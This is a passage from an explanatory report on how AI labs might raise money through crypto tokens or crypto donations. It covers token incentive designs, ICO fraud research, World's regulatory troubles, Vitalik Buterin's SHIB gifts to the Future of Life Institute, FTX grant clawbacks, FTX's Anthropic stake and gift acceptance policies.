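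### Paying contributors and spreading ownership

Tokens can also attract resources other than money, since many people outside a lab have spare GPUs, data or skills it could use. They are more likely to contribute if the lab pays them, and a lab with little cash can pay in tokens it creates itself. The contributors then hold a stake in the project, so if it does well, the gains reach more people than the shareholders of a few companies.

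Nous co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that crypto would lead people to lend idle computing "less as a donation but more as a transaction". His team had hesitated to use a blockchain until it found a way to train one model on GPUs in different places. He admitted that AI researchers distrust crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift", but he thought it was the only way to run such a large training effort democratically. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* adds that data centers would give up little by joining, since they could leave a training run whenever they got a better offer.

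Bittensor's design goes further and tries to set a price on intelligence. Rao's *Bittensor* proposes a network in which participants rank each other's models, a ledger records the scores, and the highest-ranked participants earn the most. A group could cheat by ranking its own members highly. Rao acknowledges this and suggests paying the most to participants who rank honestly. In *Incentivizing Intelligence*, Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues later restated the idea, inspired by the efficiency of financial markets.

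Sentient lets token holders influence who gets paid. They "stake" (lock up) tokens behind the models, data sets or software agents they believe in. Each year the project sets aside 2% of the token supply for rewards, and work with more tokens staked behind it receives more. Usage, revenue and the votes of selected AI experts also affect the rewards. Rewards not paid out by the end of the year stay locked.

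These systems all have to check what strangers contribute, because someone could send back corrupted results and spoil a model that thousands of others were helping to train. Malhotra said that blockchain technology could handle this, but Schwartz noted that it was unclear whether Nous could fully prevent it and still match the efficiency of a single data center. Gensyn has participants stake tokens as a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. This is a sensible deterrent where the network can detect cheating.

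Paying in tokens also doesn't remove the cost of the computing. Contributors have to sell some of their tokens to cover electricity, and if new buyers don't appear, the price falls and so does everyone's pay. Those buyers are paying for the training run, so the lab still depends indirectly on outside money. Supporters can point out that idle machines cost relatively little to use, so the bill could be smaller than at a cloud company. But a lab that needed a guaranteed block of computing on a particular date could not rely on contributors who were free to leave.

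A token that anyone can buy may still not spread the gains widely, because it can end up with a small number of large holders. Fortune found that the crypto investment firms Polychain, Digital Currency Group and dao5 bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Bittensor's token, TAO, even though Bittensor had started without an insider sale. Sentient describes 65.55% of its supply as belonging to the community, but that figure includes 19.55% for research, growth and the foundation's running costs. The team and investors together get the other 34.45%. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* estimates that ordinary holders had about 6% of Gensyn's supply on the first day of trading.

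Sentient's defenders can answer that its team must wait a year for any tokens and receives them over six years, and that the project promised the public a lower price than its investors paid. They can also say that 6% is better than nothing, since the public usually can't buy any of a private AI company. This is a fair point about access but a weaker argument about sharing the benefits of AI, because owning a token is different from owning the technology. SingularityNET's buyers got a vote and a means of paying for services. Prime Intellect's plan to share ownership of the models themselves comes much closer to what Goertzel wanted.

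The more ownership a lab gives token holders, the less it can claim that the sale leaves its board in control. A university that used tokens to buy computing in advance would have no say over what the lab built, but a holder with a vote and a share in the models would expect a say, and might object if the board delayed a profitable release for safety reasons. A mission-driven lab would have to decide which kind of token to sell before it could tell which of these arguments applied.

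## The case against: credibility, staff and unintended effects

Critics of token sales would say that a mission-driven lab shouldn't sell tokens at all, however carefully it drafts the terms. In January 2018, Musk predicted a massive loss of credibility and Altman reported that some of the safety team worried about unintended effects, but these two objections, the only ones on record from that month, are too brief to make that case. Musk testified in 2026 that he had opposed a "cryptocoin issuance", according to AIChief's *The ICO OpenAI Almost Had*, which reposts The Verge's trial coverage.

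Musk's remark about things that seem too good to be true suggests that he had fraud in mind, though he didn't use the word. The other arguments below, about prices, staff and buyers, are reconstructed from how token markets work and what happened to other projects. No published email shows anyone at OpenAI making them at the time.

Credibility mattered a great deal to OpenAI. On the night he accepted Musk's decision, Brockman wrote that the lab's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". OpenAI had far less money than Google, so it depended on researchers and donors believing what it said about its mission. Looking greedy hurts a lab in that position more than it hurts an ordinary start-up.

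### The reputation of coin offerings

Fraud was common in initial coin offerings (ICOs) when OpenAI was considering its coin. In *Initial Coin Offerings, Information Disclosure, and Fraud*, Hornuf, Kück and Schwienbacher (2020) studied 1,393 ICOs that took place between September 2016 and July 2018 and found 274 suspected or confirmed frauds, about one in five. They searched the web for each project's name together with "fraud", "scam" and similar words. They classed a fraud as suspected if reputable media had reported it, and as confirmed if a regulator, the issuer or another trustworthy source had acknowledged it. They also classed as confirmed any case in which the issuer stopped communicating two weeks after the sale and never resumed.

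Phua, Sang and colleagues, in *Trust, but verify*, put the share of scams at about 40%. They collected 13 months of snapshots of 5,935 ICOs from five websites that list upcoming sales. In 34% of cases, the websites gave conflicting facts about the same sale, such as its end date or fundraising limit. Sales with at least one conflict had more than three times the odds of being a scam. Because many victims never come forward, they used a statistical model to estimate how many scams had gone undetected, and estimated losses of $12 billion. The 40% figure depends on that model, while the one-in-five figure omits scams the press missed. Either figure is high enough to make Musk's worry reasonable.

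But outsiders, rather than founders, committed most of the confirmed frauds. Hornuf and colleagues list 128 confirmed cases of phishing or hacking, and 25 in which the issuer took the money and vanished. When CoinDash, an Israeli project, opened its public sale in July 2017, an attacker replaced the payment address on its website. Buyers sent 43,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to the wrong address within seven minutes. The thief later returned 30,000. An honest AI lab could suffer the same attack, and its supporters would be good targets because many would be buying crypto for the first time.

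An honest lab would also struggle to set itself apart by publishing more information. Fraudulent issuers were less likely than others to explain how they would spend the money (28.5% against 45.4%), but Hornuf and colleagues found that this barely helped to predict fraud after controlling for other features. Projects that published their code had a fraud risk about seven percentage points higher, probably because the code helped hackers. The organizers of one fake offering, Benebit, used staff photographs from a British school on their team page, spent about $500,000 on marketing and earned high ratings from ICO review sites before disappearing with $2.7 million.

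The fraudulent sales were also large, raising $41.4 million on average, compared with $18.8 million for the whole sample. Part of the difference may be because the study identified frauds through press reports, and journalists pay more attention to big sales. Even so, a $10 billion offering, more than 500 times the sample average, would have attracted many journalists and thieves.

The risk was that people would see a respected charity using a method they associated with swindlers, even though OpenAI had real researchers with published work and nobody would have confused it with Benebit for long. Its famous founders might have made this worse. Phua and colleagues found that celebrity endorsements were strongly associated with scams, and in early 2018 Musk was the most famous person connected with OpenAI.

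### A price that moves every day

A listed token gets a new price every few seconds, whereas a private company's shares usually get one only when it raises money or lets staff sell. If a lab finds a dangerous ability in a new model and delays the release by six months, its equity investors can question the board about the decision, but token holders can sell within minutes, and any fall in the price is public. A fall also reduces the value of the lab's reserve of its own tokens, so even an honest board has a reason to release early and to announce good news often.

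This argument also applies to labs listed on a stock market, because their shares have a daily price too. OpenAI took its first formal step towards a listing in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman's WLD Extends Rally After Eightco Reveals 8.4% Stake*. But a young research lab can sell a token years before it could list its shares, when it has no revenue to steady the price and investors have little to judge it by except announcements.

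Staff who own tokens have a more personal conflict. *Worldcoin's price seesaws* (Weiss, 2023) reports that WLD, the token of an identity project Altman co-founded, fell from about $2.04 to $1.84 after OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, then rose to $2.54 over the weekend as the board considered bringing him back. If OpenAI had paid a researcher in its own token, and that token had moved in the same way, a $1 million holding would have lost about $98,000 on the Friday and been up about $245,000 by Sunday. While the directors were deciding whether they could trust their chief executive, the staff who protested would have seen their savings rise as his return looked more likely. OpenAI's employees already had a financial interest in the outcome, but they couldn't follow its value hour by hour on a public market.

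The staff's own work would also affect the token's price. A safety team that published a serious flaw in the lab's model could reduce its colleagues' pay, while an impressive demonstration could increase it. Anyone who saw either result before it was published could trade on it. A mission-driven lab needs staff who will report bad results, so this is probably the most serious of the reconstructed objections.

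The usual remedies, such as trading blackouts and vesting, solve only part of the problem. Worldcoin, as the identity project was then called, faced allegations of insider trading and price manipulation, which it denied. FinanceFeeds' *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin denies insider trading allegations* reports that its policy forbade insiders to disclose confidential information relevant to buying WLD, and that a trading blackout covered them at the relevant times. A blackout stops insiders from trading on a secret, but they still want the price to rise. Similarly, a researcher whose tokens vest over four years has a reason to avoid bad news throughout that period, especially just before a batch unlocks. A lab could remove most of the conflict by paying no tokens to staff and forbidding them to buy any, but it would then lose the hiring advantage that was one reason to issue a token.

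### Buyers the lab can't choose and can't repay

Phua and colleagues also examined the crypto wallets that held the new tokens ten days after each sale. Wallets with tokens from the misrepresented sales held less money, spread it across fewer assets and traded less often, which suggests that their owners were less experienced. An honest lab might attract such buyers without seeking them out, because a charity's name can make an investment look safe.

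Donors to a lab don't expect their money back, but people who pay $500 for a token that falls to $50 may feel that the lab cheated them, whatever the white paper said about risk. They probably couldn't recover their money. By January 2021 the SEC had won $88.9 million in refunds through its cases against ICOs and other crypto offerings, less than 1% of the losses that Phua and colleagues estimated.

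A lab also cannot decide who holds its token. It can vet the buyers in a private sale, just as OpenAI could pick its first investors, but once the token trades, anyone with an exchange account can buy it. According to Asianet Newsable, Eightco, a listed company, disclosed in June 2026 that it held more than 283 million WLD, about 8.4% of the tokens in circulation, and about $90 million of indirect OpenAI equity. WLD's developers could not have refused a purchase on the open market, and they cannot remove Eightco as a holder now.

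OpenAI could abandon its coin easily because it hadn't sold any. A lab that changed its mind after a sale would have to buy the tokens back. If it had sold 100 million at $1 and they now traded at $4, it would need at least $400 million, and its own purchases would push the price higher. If they had fallen to 20 cents, it could buy them all for about $20 million, but the people who paid $1 would have lost $80 million. OpenAI has rebuilt its corporate structure twice since 2018, each time negotiating with a limited number of investors, which would not be possible with thousands of anonymous token holders. Of all the reconstructed reasons, the difficulty of reversing a sale comes closest to Altman's phrase about effects "in the future", but any link is a guess.

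### World as a test case

WLD is the token of World, formerly Worldcoin. Altman chairs its developer, Tools for Humanity. A metal sphere called the Orb scans people's irises and gives them a digital ID to prove they are human. In many countries they also receive WLD. Thubron reports in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users* that the project has scanned about 17.5 million people and hopes to reach a billion. World is the closest thing to a test of Musk's prediction, because a founder of a leading AI lab publicly backed a token and there are several years of results.

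Regulators in many countries have intervened. The table draws on Thubron, Información's *¿Qué ha sido de Worldcoin* (2026), HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity hired two law firms to probe bribery*.

| Place | What the authorities did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Banned the project a month after launch; a court later ordered it to delete the data | Consent that fell short of the law |
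| Spain | Ordered a halt to scanning in March 2024 and froze the data already collected | Handling of biometric data |
| Bavaria, Germany | Found a breach of EU data protection law and ordered the deletion of iris records | Handling of sensitive biometric data |
| Thailand | Ordered a halt in November 2025 and the deletion of 1.2 million people's data | Data protection and licensing |

Thubron adds Hong Kong, Portugal, Indonesia and Brazil to the list, and names privacy as the main reason. These regulators objected to the iris scans, which a lab that sold computing in advance would have no reason to collect. The token still played a part, because paying people with it persuaded them to hand over their data. Información notes that such incentives can invalidate consent under European law.

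World's other troubles have more to do with its token, WLD, which traded above $11 in March 2024 and at $0.57 in January 2026, a fall of about 95%. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 ZachXBT, a well-known crypto investigator, called the token's design "predatory" and alleged that insiders were selling as the supply grew. Biometric Update reports that a staff member accused senior leaders of approving six- and seven-figure payments to a foreign firm to boost WLD's price. Tools for Humanity hired a law firm to investigate and said in general terms that it follows the law wherever it operates. The allegation remains unproven, but a lab that issues a token faces a temptation to boost its price that other labs do not.

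Worldcoin lost credibility with at least one person who says he worked there. Nadir Hajarabi publicly described it as "a great mission and vision but a horrendous execution", according to Protos' *Alleged Worldcoin whistleblower steps forward, says they're aiding authorities*, and said he had written to the legal team and the chief executive without getting a satisfactory answer. A mission-driven lab would worry about this kind of complaint, from someone who joined for the mission and left over how the organization pursued it.

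It is much harder to say whether any of this hurt OpenAI, and no survey or study seems to have measured it. When the board fired Altman, people speculated that his side ventures, especially Worldcoin, had something to do with it, but the board said only that he had not been consistently candid. His trustworthiness came up again at the 2026 trial. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) describes Musk accusing OpenAI of trying to steal a charity and Altman replying that Musk wanted control and profit. World doesn't appear in that exchange, although Musk had good reason to use anything that would embarrass Altman.

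The visible influence ran from the lab to the token. Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT's success renewed interest in Worldcoin. During the firing, one WLD trader wrote on the project's chat server that Altman and OpenAI were "the only reason why I am trading", according to Fortune (2023). Traders were still buying WLD in June 2026 as a proxy for OpenAI's expected listing, though it gives them no claim on OpenAI. If a lab's news moves an unrelated token this much, it would presumably move the lab's own token more.

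World is therefore better evidence for the argument about daily prices than for Musk's prediction. Its effect on OpenAI's reputation may have been small because the two are separate companies, or because ChatGPT's success overshadowed it. A small safety lab that sold its own token would have neither advantage.

### What supporters can say in reply

Supporters of a token sale can accept much of this and still argue that good design would prevent the worst of it. A lab could keep the proceeds in dollars, publish audited accounts, lock up insiders' tokens and cap how much each person can buy in the first sale. Research on fraud partly supports them. Phua and colleagues found fewer misrepresentations among ICOs launched shortly after news of regulatory action, so issuers do respond to pressure. Hornuf and colleagues don't expect voluntary disclosure to help buyers much, but they think specialized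 platforms or professional investors who checked an issuer's claims might. A well-known lab could afford such checks. But none of these measures would stop the price from falling. Tools for Humanity extended the lock-up on its team's tokens, and WLD holders who bought near the peak still lost most of their money.

Another reply is that people think about crypto differently now. In 2018 a coin offering looked disreputable to much of the technology industry, and World kept its token out of the United States until April 2025, when its developer launched there (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). That shows a friendlier legal climate, but not that people trust crypto. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Meta about reported plans to add a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady value, to its platforms. She cited risks to privacy, competition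 and financial stability, and brought up Libra, Meta's abandoned currency project, according to the law firm Akin (2026). AI researchers are the people a lab most needs to convince, and Malhotra of Nous, who favors using crypto, also conceded that they distrust it.

The strongest reply to critics is that every large funder reduces a lab's credibility somewhat. OpenAI decided against a token sale and took Microsoft's money, and Musk later accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of charitable trust. Courthouse News reports that he sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the company had still spent weeks defending its honesty in public. A fair comparison would set a token sale against the deal the lab would otherwise make, rather than against a gift from a donor who asks for nothing.

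A token sale isn't clearly better than a large corporate investment. Microsoft's investment gave critics one company to watch and OpenAI one company to bargain with, and it brought in billions. A lab that sold a token for a few tens of millions might suffer similar damage while raising much less. If the lab's alternative is also small, such as a modest equity round from people it knows, the token looks even worse.

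### Evidence that would help decide

The effect on hiring would be the quickest to check. A lab considering a token could survey its staff and recent applicants anonymously, before any announcement, on whether a sale would make them leave or turn down an offer. Altman's plan to consult OpenAI's staff was an informal version of this. Researchers could also compare job acceptance rates across the industry, between AI companies that issued tokens and similar ones that raised equity. If the rates were about the same, Musk's claim would be much weaker, at least for recruitment.

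Anyone could test the argument about daily prices, because projects publish their unlock schedules and exchanges record prices. If token-funded AI projects announce more good news in the weeks before insiders' tokens unlock, and publish fewer unfavorable results than labs without a token, critics are right to worry about staff conflicts. If the timing shows no pattern, blackouts and vesting may work better than critics expect.

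Blockchain records could also be used to trace what happened to buyers. Phua and colleagues used wallets to judge how experienced buyers were, and other researchers could count how many holders sold at a loss and how many ever exchanged a token for the promised service. If most buyers used their tokens for computing, it would be hard to describe the sale as a charity profiting from gamblers.

The effect on donors may be the hardest to measure, because few nonprofits have sold a token and those that did were often set up to sell it. To measure it, an established AI charity would have to announce a sale and publish its donations before and after. Even then, some donors might leave only because the charity no longer seemed to need their money.

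## Taking crypto money without issuing a token

A lab that accepts the objections to issuing a token can still take crypto money as a gift, a grant or an equity investment. Because it sells nothing to the public and has no token price to defend, it may avoid the loss of credibility that Musk predicted. Several AI organizations have taken crypto money this way, and two received hundreds of millions of dollars. They avoided the problems of issuing a token, but some had serious trouble with the funder or the asset.

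### Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

The anonymous creator of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke token, sent half of its supply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, without being asked. In May 2021, when the tokens were worth a fortune, Buterin gave some to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis, and some to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies. He destroyed most of the rest.

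FLI spent less than $500,000 in 2020, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and still had only four employees at the end of 2021, according to Intellispect, a database of such filings. For 2021 it reported $665.9 million in noncash gifts, about 1,400 times its spending the year before. Nearly all of that was presumably Buterin's tokens.

FLI ended up with less than that. It reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021, so even if it sold every token that year, it received about $542 million. In December it held $78 million in cash and savings, $335 million in assets it classed as securities, and $124 million in other assets, which may have included unsold tokens.

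CryptoRelief's sale records show how a charity gets cash for a joke token. DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze* puts the value of its tokens at $1.02 billion on the day of the donation, but nobody was offering that much for them. Buterin predicted that "after you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it". SHIB's price fell 33% after the donation (Fortune, 2021), before CryptoRelief had sold much. Within weeks, The Block (2021) put the value of the whole fund, including its other coins, at about $375 million.

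Wintermute, a British token-trading firm, offered to sell the SHIB at cost. It sold in several batches across many exchanges and raised $463.9 million, about 45% of the headline value. Its chief executive had expected to recover half at best. FLI's higher figure of 81% probably has a different starting point. If FLI valued its tokens after the 33% fall, the 81% excludes a large part of the loss.

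CryptoRelief also had trouble turning the proceeds of its token sale into money it could spend. Wintermute paid in USDC, a stablecoin, and Indian rules prevented the fund from spending foreign crypto proceeds in India directly. The fund set up a company in the United Arab Emirates and an account with a bank in Puerto Rico. Transfers of $1 million and $500,000 passed through a wallet belonging to Alameda Research, the trading firm that collapsed along with the crypto exchange FTX the following year. Nobody told DL News who had chosen that route. Nearly two years after the gift, only $58 million had reached charities, $274 million was still in crypto (mostly USDC), and the fund had sent $100 million back to Buterin to give away himself.

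### Who paid, and who objected

SHIB's other holders were the first to complain. One wrote on CryptoRelief's chat server that 300,000 people were watching their savings melt. The objection has some merit, since every dollar the charities received came from someone who bought SHIB. FLI had not created or promoted the token, but its money came from much the same kind of buyer that critics of a lab's own coin worry about.

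Eric Wall, a crypto trader, told DL News that developers often sent Buterin tokens hoping he would make them look legitimate by using them. He thought the donation had made SHIB less likely to fade away. FLI added a little to that effect by crediting "the generosity of cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community" when it announced a $25 million program of research grants that summer (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*).

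Buterin has since become a critic too. According to Particle News, a weak source that summarizes other outlets' stories, he no longer considers himself closely aligned with FLI. He objects that FLI moved from research towards cultural and political advocacy, and warns that well-funded AI lobbying can have authoritarian results, such as pressure to ban open-source models. He also says he expected the SHIB to fetch only $10–25 million. Particle News puts the total that FLI and CryptoRelief raised at around $500 million, which seems too low because CryptoRelief alone received $464 million.

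The Future of Life Institute's largest donor disagrees with it in public but can do little to change its policy. FLI's *Finances* page describes his gift as unconditional and states that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. For a board worried about control, this is the best feature of a gift, since a large shareholder with the same complaint might have replaced a director.

Buterin's gift still pays for FLI's work, but the money is hard to trace. In 2022 FLI granted $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments, so its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million, according to its financial statements for that year. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director. A single donor accounted for 99% of FLI's revenue. FLI says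 that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so it probably moved much of the money to Lightcone in 2022 and now draws on it each year.

A separate endowment can be prudent, since a lawsuit against FLI would not automatically reach it, but it also makes the charity harder to judge. Someone who looked only at FLI's balance sheet would see $4.3 million in net assets and might not guess that it had spent $46.2 million that year, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications.

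Much of the recent crypto-funded giving to AI work also traces back to Buterin. Particle News reports that he has allocated about $40 million to open-source defensive technology, including secure hardware, cybersecurity and early detection of pandemics. He calls this approach of speeding up protective technologies "d/acc". He chose the purpose of this money himself, perhaps because of how FLI used his earlier unconditional gift.

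### Sell now or hold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, received two large crypto gifts in the same spring. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous crypto investor gave it 3,001 MKR, a token whose holders vote on how the stablecoin project MakerDAO is run. Vitalik Buterin gave it 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

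MIRI sold the MKR for $15,592,829, or nearly $5,200 per token. A charity that kept the tokens would have held a volatile asset and votes in a financial project it knew little about. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. Because MIRI held dollars, it knew in May 2021 how much it would have in 2025.

For example, a hypothetical lab receives tokens worth $10 million and spends $2 million a year. It can sell them all now, at 5% below the quoted price because the sale pushes the price down, or sell $2 million worth at the start of each year.

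| What the lab does | What the price does | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sells everything now | Makes no difference | 4 years 9 months |
| Sells $2 million a year | Falls 60% during the first year, then stays there | 2 years 7 months |
| Sells $2 million a year | Doubles during the first year, then stays there | 9 years |

If the two price changes are equally likely, the tokens gain 20% on average, but a lab that holds them has an even chance of running out of money in its third year. It would then have to dismiss researchers it could not easily rehire, and the extra years in the good case would not make up for that. A lab also has no special knowledge of token prices. A donor who believes a token will rise can keep it and give more later, which leaves the risk with the person who wants to take it.

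There are two exceptions. A token like SHIB has too few buyers for anyone to sell a large holding in a day, so the charity has to sell in batches and accept the risk in the meantime. It should set the schedule beforehand so that it isn't tempted to wait for a recovery each time the price falls. If the gift is meant to last for decades, the charity also shouldn't keep it all in cash. It should sell the tokens and buy a mix of ordinary investments, though these can lose money too. FLI held almost no crypto by the end of 2022, and it lost $150.8 million that year, when stock markets were also falling sharply. Over two years, its losses on the gift came to about 41% of the value it had first recorded.

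A lab can hold stablecoins briefly before converting them to cash, but they are a poor place to keep money for long. In March 2023 USDC briefly traded below 90 cents on the dollar, after its issuer disclosed that some of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

### The FTX grants

A charity that takes a grant from a crypto company may still have to worry about the source of the money years after spending it.

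Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a crypto exchange once valued at $32 billion, and controlled Alameda. He had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) described him as a major donor to AI safety, the field that tries to keep a powerful future AI from destroying humanity. He funded this work mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year.

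The fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' deposits.

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that cites a count by The New York Times. About $500 million of that was an investment in one company, Anthropic, which left roughly $30 million for everybody else, so the field depended less on FTX grants than the total suggests. For a small institute, though, a grant of one or two million dollars could be most of a year's budget.

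Recipients still waiting for promised money had to find it elsewhere, sometimes after hiring people in the expectation of getting it. If the money had already arrived, they faced a possible clawback, in which the people managing a bankrupt company's estate recover payments it made before the collapse.

US bankruptcy law lets the estate reclaim a payment made in the two years before the filing if the company meant to cheat its creditors. The estate can also reclaim it, whatever the company's intentions, if the company was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. State laws often reach back four years. Grants are easy to challenge because the company gets nothing obvious in return. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep only as much as it gave value for, and an institute would struggle to show that a paper on AI safety was worth $1 million to FTX. Congress has protected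 many ordinary donations by individuals, generally up to 15% of their income for the year, but that protection doesn't cover gifts from companies. The Future Fund was nine months old when FTX failed, so every grant it had paid fell within the two years.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, had received $1.25 million. ARC announced within weeks that it would return the money, which it said morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not the law required repayment.

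The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Altman and many researchers signed, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. In October 2023, the FTX estate asked a court for permission to subpoena CAIS's records, saying that CAIS had declined to account for the money voluntarily. A demand for records doesn't show that a charity did anything wrong, but it costs money to answer, and this one put the center's name in headlines about FTX.

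Effective Ventures, a group of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, repaid the most of the three. About a year after the collapse, it agreed in a settlement with the estate to pay $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, and Will MacAskill, who advised its Future Fund, had both been on Effective Ventures' boards. The UK's charity regulator opened an inquiry into the British charity in January 2023.

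ARC had the simplest choice, since its grant was small and its founder could raise money elsewhere. The choice was harder for other boards. Directors have a duty to protect the charity's assets, and returning money that nobody has formally demanded seems to conflict with that duty. A premature payment could also go to the wrong party. But an institute that keeps the money may pay lawyers for a year and then hand over all of it anyway, as Effective Ventures did. The best compromise seems to be to set the money aside at once and negotiate a release from further claims, but only an institute that hasn't spent its grant can do that.

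Recipients who waited for the FTX estate to lose interest risked being sued. The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. As that deadline arrived in November 2024, it filed more than thirty cases, several of them against nonprofits and political committees that had taken FTX money, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

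Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, received far more money from FTX than any charity did and had far less trouble as a result. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic's $580 million funding round in April 2022. By early 2024, after Anthropic had issued more shares to others, FTX's stake was a little under 8%.

The shares carried no votes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that Bankman-Fried had seemed to care about AI safety, but that there were enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him only non-voting shares. The lack of votes supports his account, though he gave it in hindsight.

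The estate had no reason to claw back the $500 million, because FTX had received valuable shares in exchange. It sold the shares to repay creditors. In March 2024 it agreed to sell about two-thirds of them for $884 million, at $30 a share. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Others included the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity. The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million, and the investment firm G Squared was the largest buyer. The sales raised about $1.34 billion in total, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

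FTX's shares in Anthropic were non-voting, which mattered more after FTX collapsed than before. If they had carried votes, nearly 8% of Anthropic's votes would have passed to lawyers whose only duty was to get the most money for FTX's creditors, and then to buyers Anthropic had not picked. Anthropic still had some influence over the sale. Press reports at the time said its founders could object to a buyer and that the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. A lab with a traded token has no such power over who buys the token.

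The episode also shows a drawback of the advice to sell at once. The estate sold at a price that valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, and by September 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion. The price per share rose by less, because Anthropic had issued more shares, but the creditors still missed a very large gain. The estate was still right to sell, because it owed people money and could not risk their repayment on one young company. A charity with salaries to pay is in a similar position.

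An investor with non-voting shares still has some influence. If it supplied 86% of one round, as FTX did, it can make the next one difficult by declining to take part, though FTX never had the chance to do this.

### What a board can do before the money arrives

A board should begin by asking who is paying and where the money came from, although the FTX case shows that the answers may reveal little. Sequoia Capital, one of the most experienced venture capital firms, invested more than $200 million in FTX and wrote it all off. A small charity could hardly have vetted FTX better, but it could have asked how much of the donor's wealth was in tokens issued by the donor's own company. Such wealth can vanish in a week, even without fraud. The run on FTX began after a leaked balance sheet showed that FTT, the exchange's own token, made up much of Alameda's assets.

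It also helps to know which person or company will send the money, because a gift from an individual's own income has more legal protection than one from a trading firm. Bankman-Fried gave through several bodies, including the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund and a family foundation he set up with his brother. The family foundation gave the newsroom ProPublica a $5 million grant.

A gift acceptance policy settles such matters in writing before any donor is waiting for an answer. It lists the assets the charity will take, the payers it will refuse, and the people who decide. FLI refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, because it campaigns on how governments should treat those companies. A lab that took crypto money could also bar anyone who helps run a donor's fund from sitting on its board, or at least from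 voting on that donor's grants. Such a rule would have dealt with the overlap at Effective Ventures.

The policy has to cover unsolicited gifts. Anyone can send tokens to a wallet whose address is public, as the creator of SHIB did to Buterin, and a promoter could then advertise that a famous AI lab held its coin. The lab could publish a rule that it sells or destroys unsolicited tokens and endorses none of them. It also needs a wallet that requires several officers to approve each payment, an account with an exchange or broker, and a fixed deadline for converting gifts to dollars. CryptoRelief had to arrange most of this after the money arrived.

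Clawback is harder to plan for. To be completely safe from it, a charity would have to leave a crypto company's gifts unspent for at least two years, which defeats the purpose of a grant to hire researchers now. Keeping back a quarter of the money would help with legal fees but would not cover full repayment, which Effective Ventures had to make. Limiting how much comes from any one company protects a lab better. A lab that took a tenth of its annual budget from one crypto company, and had to return two years of gifts, would owe a fifth of one year's spending, which would be painful but which the lab could survive.

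## How much money token sales have raised and how long it lasted

The largest token sale on record was still running when OpenAI's founders discussed a $10 billion coin offering in January 2018. Block.one, the company behind the EOS blockchain, sold 900 million tokens between June 2017 and June 2018, according to the SEC (2019). The Block's *Block.one agrees to pay $24M penalty for unregistered EOS ICO* (2019) puts the proceeds at $4.1 billion, or about $4.56 a token.

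The messaging company Telegram began selling a coin called the Gram in the same month that OpenAI considered its own. Telegram had raised more than $1.7 billion by October 2019, when the SEC (2019) went to court to stop the offering. It sold about 2.9 billion Grams to only 171 buyers, according to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), so the average buyer paid nearly $10 million.

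SingularityNET's sale is the closest early parallel to an AI lab selling a coin. It was much smaller, raising $36 million in December 2017.

| Sale | Raised | Share of OpenAI's $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | $4.1 billion | 41% |
| Telegram | $1.7 billion | 17% |
| SingularityNET | $36 million | 0.4% |

### Could OpenAI have raised it?

Block.one's EOS sale is the best evidence that a very large sale was possible. Block.one raised billions of dollars before its blockchain was running, and OpenAI had better-known founders and published research. But Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018), in *Digital Tulips?*, counted about $12 billion raised by more than 1,000 start-ups in the 16 months from January 2017, and OpenAI alone would have needed five-sixths of that.

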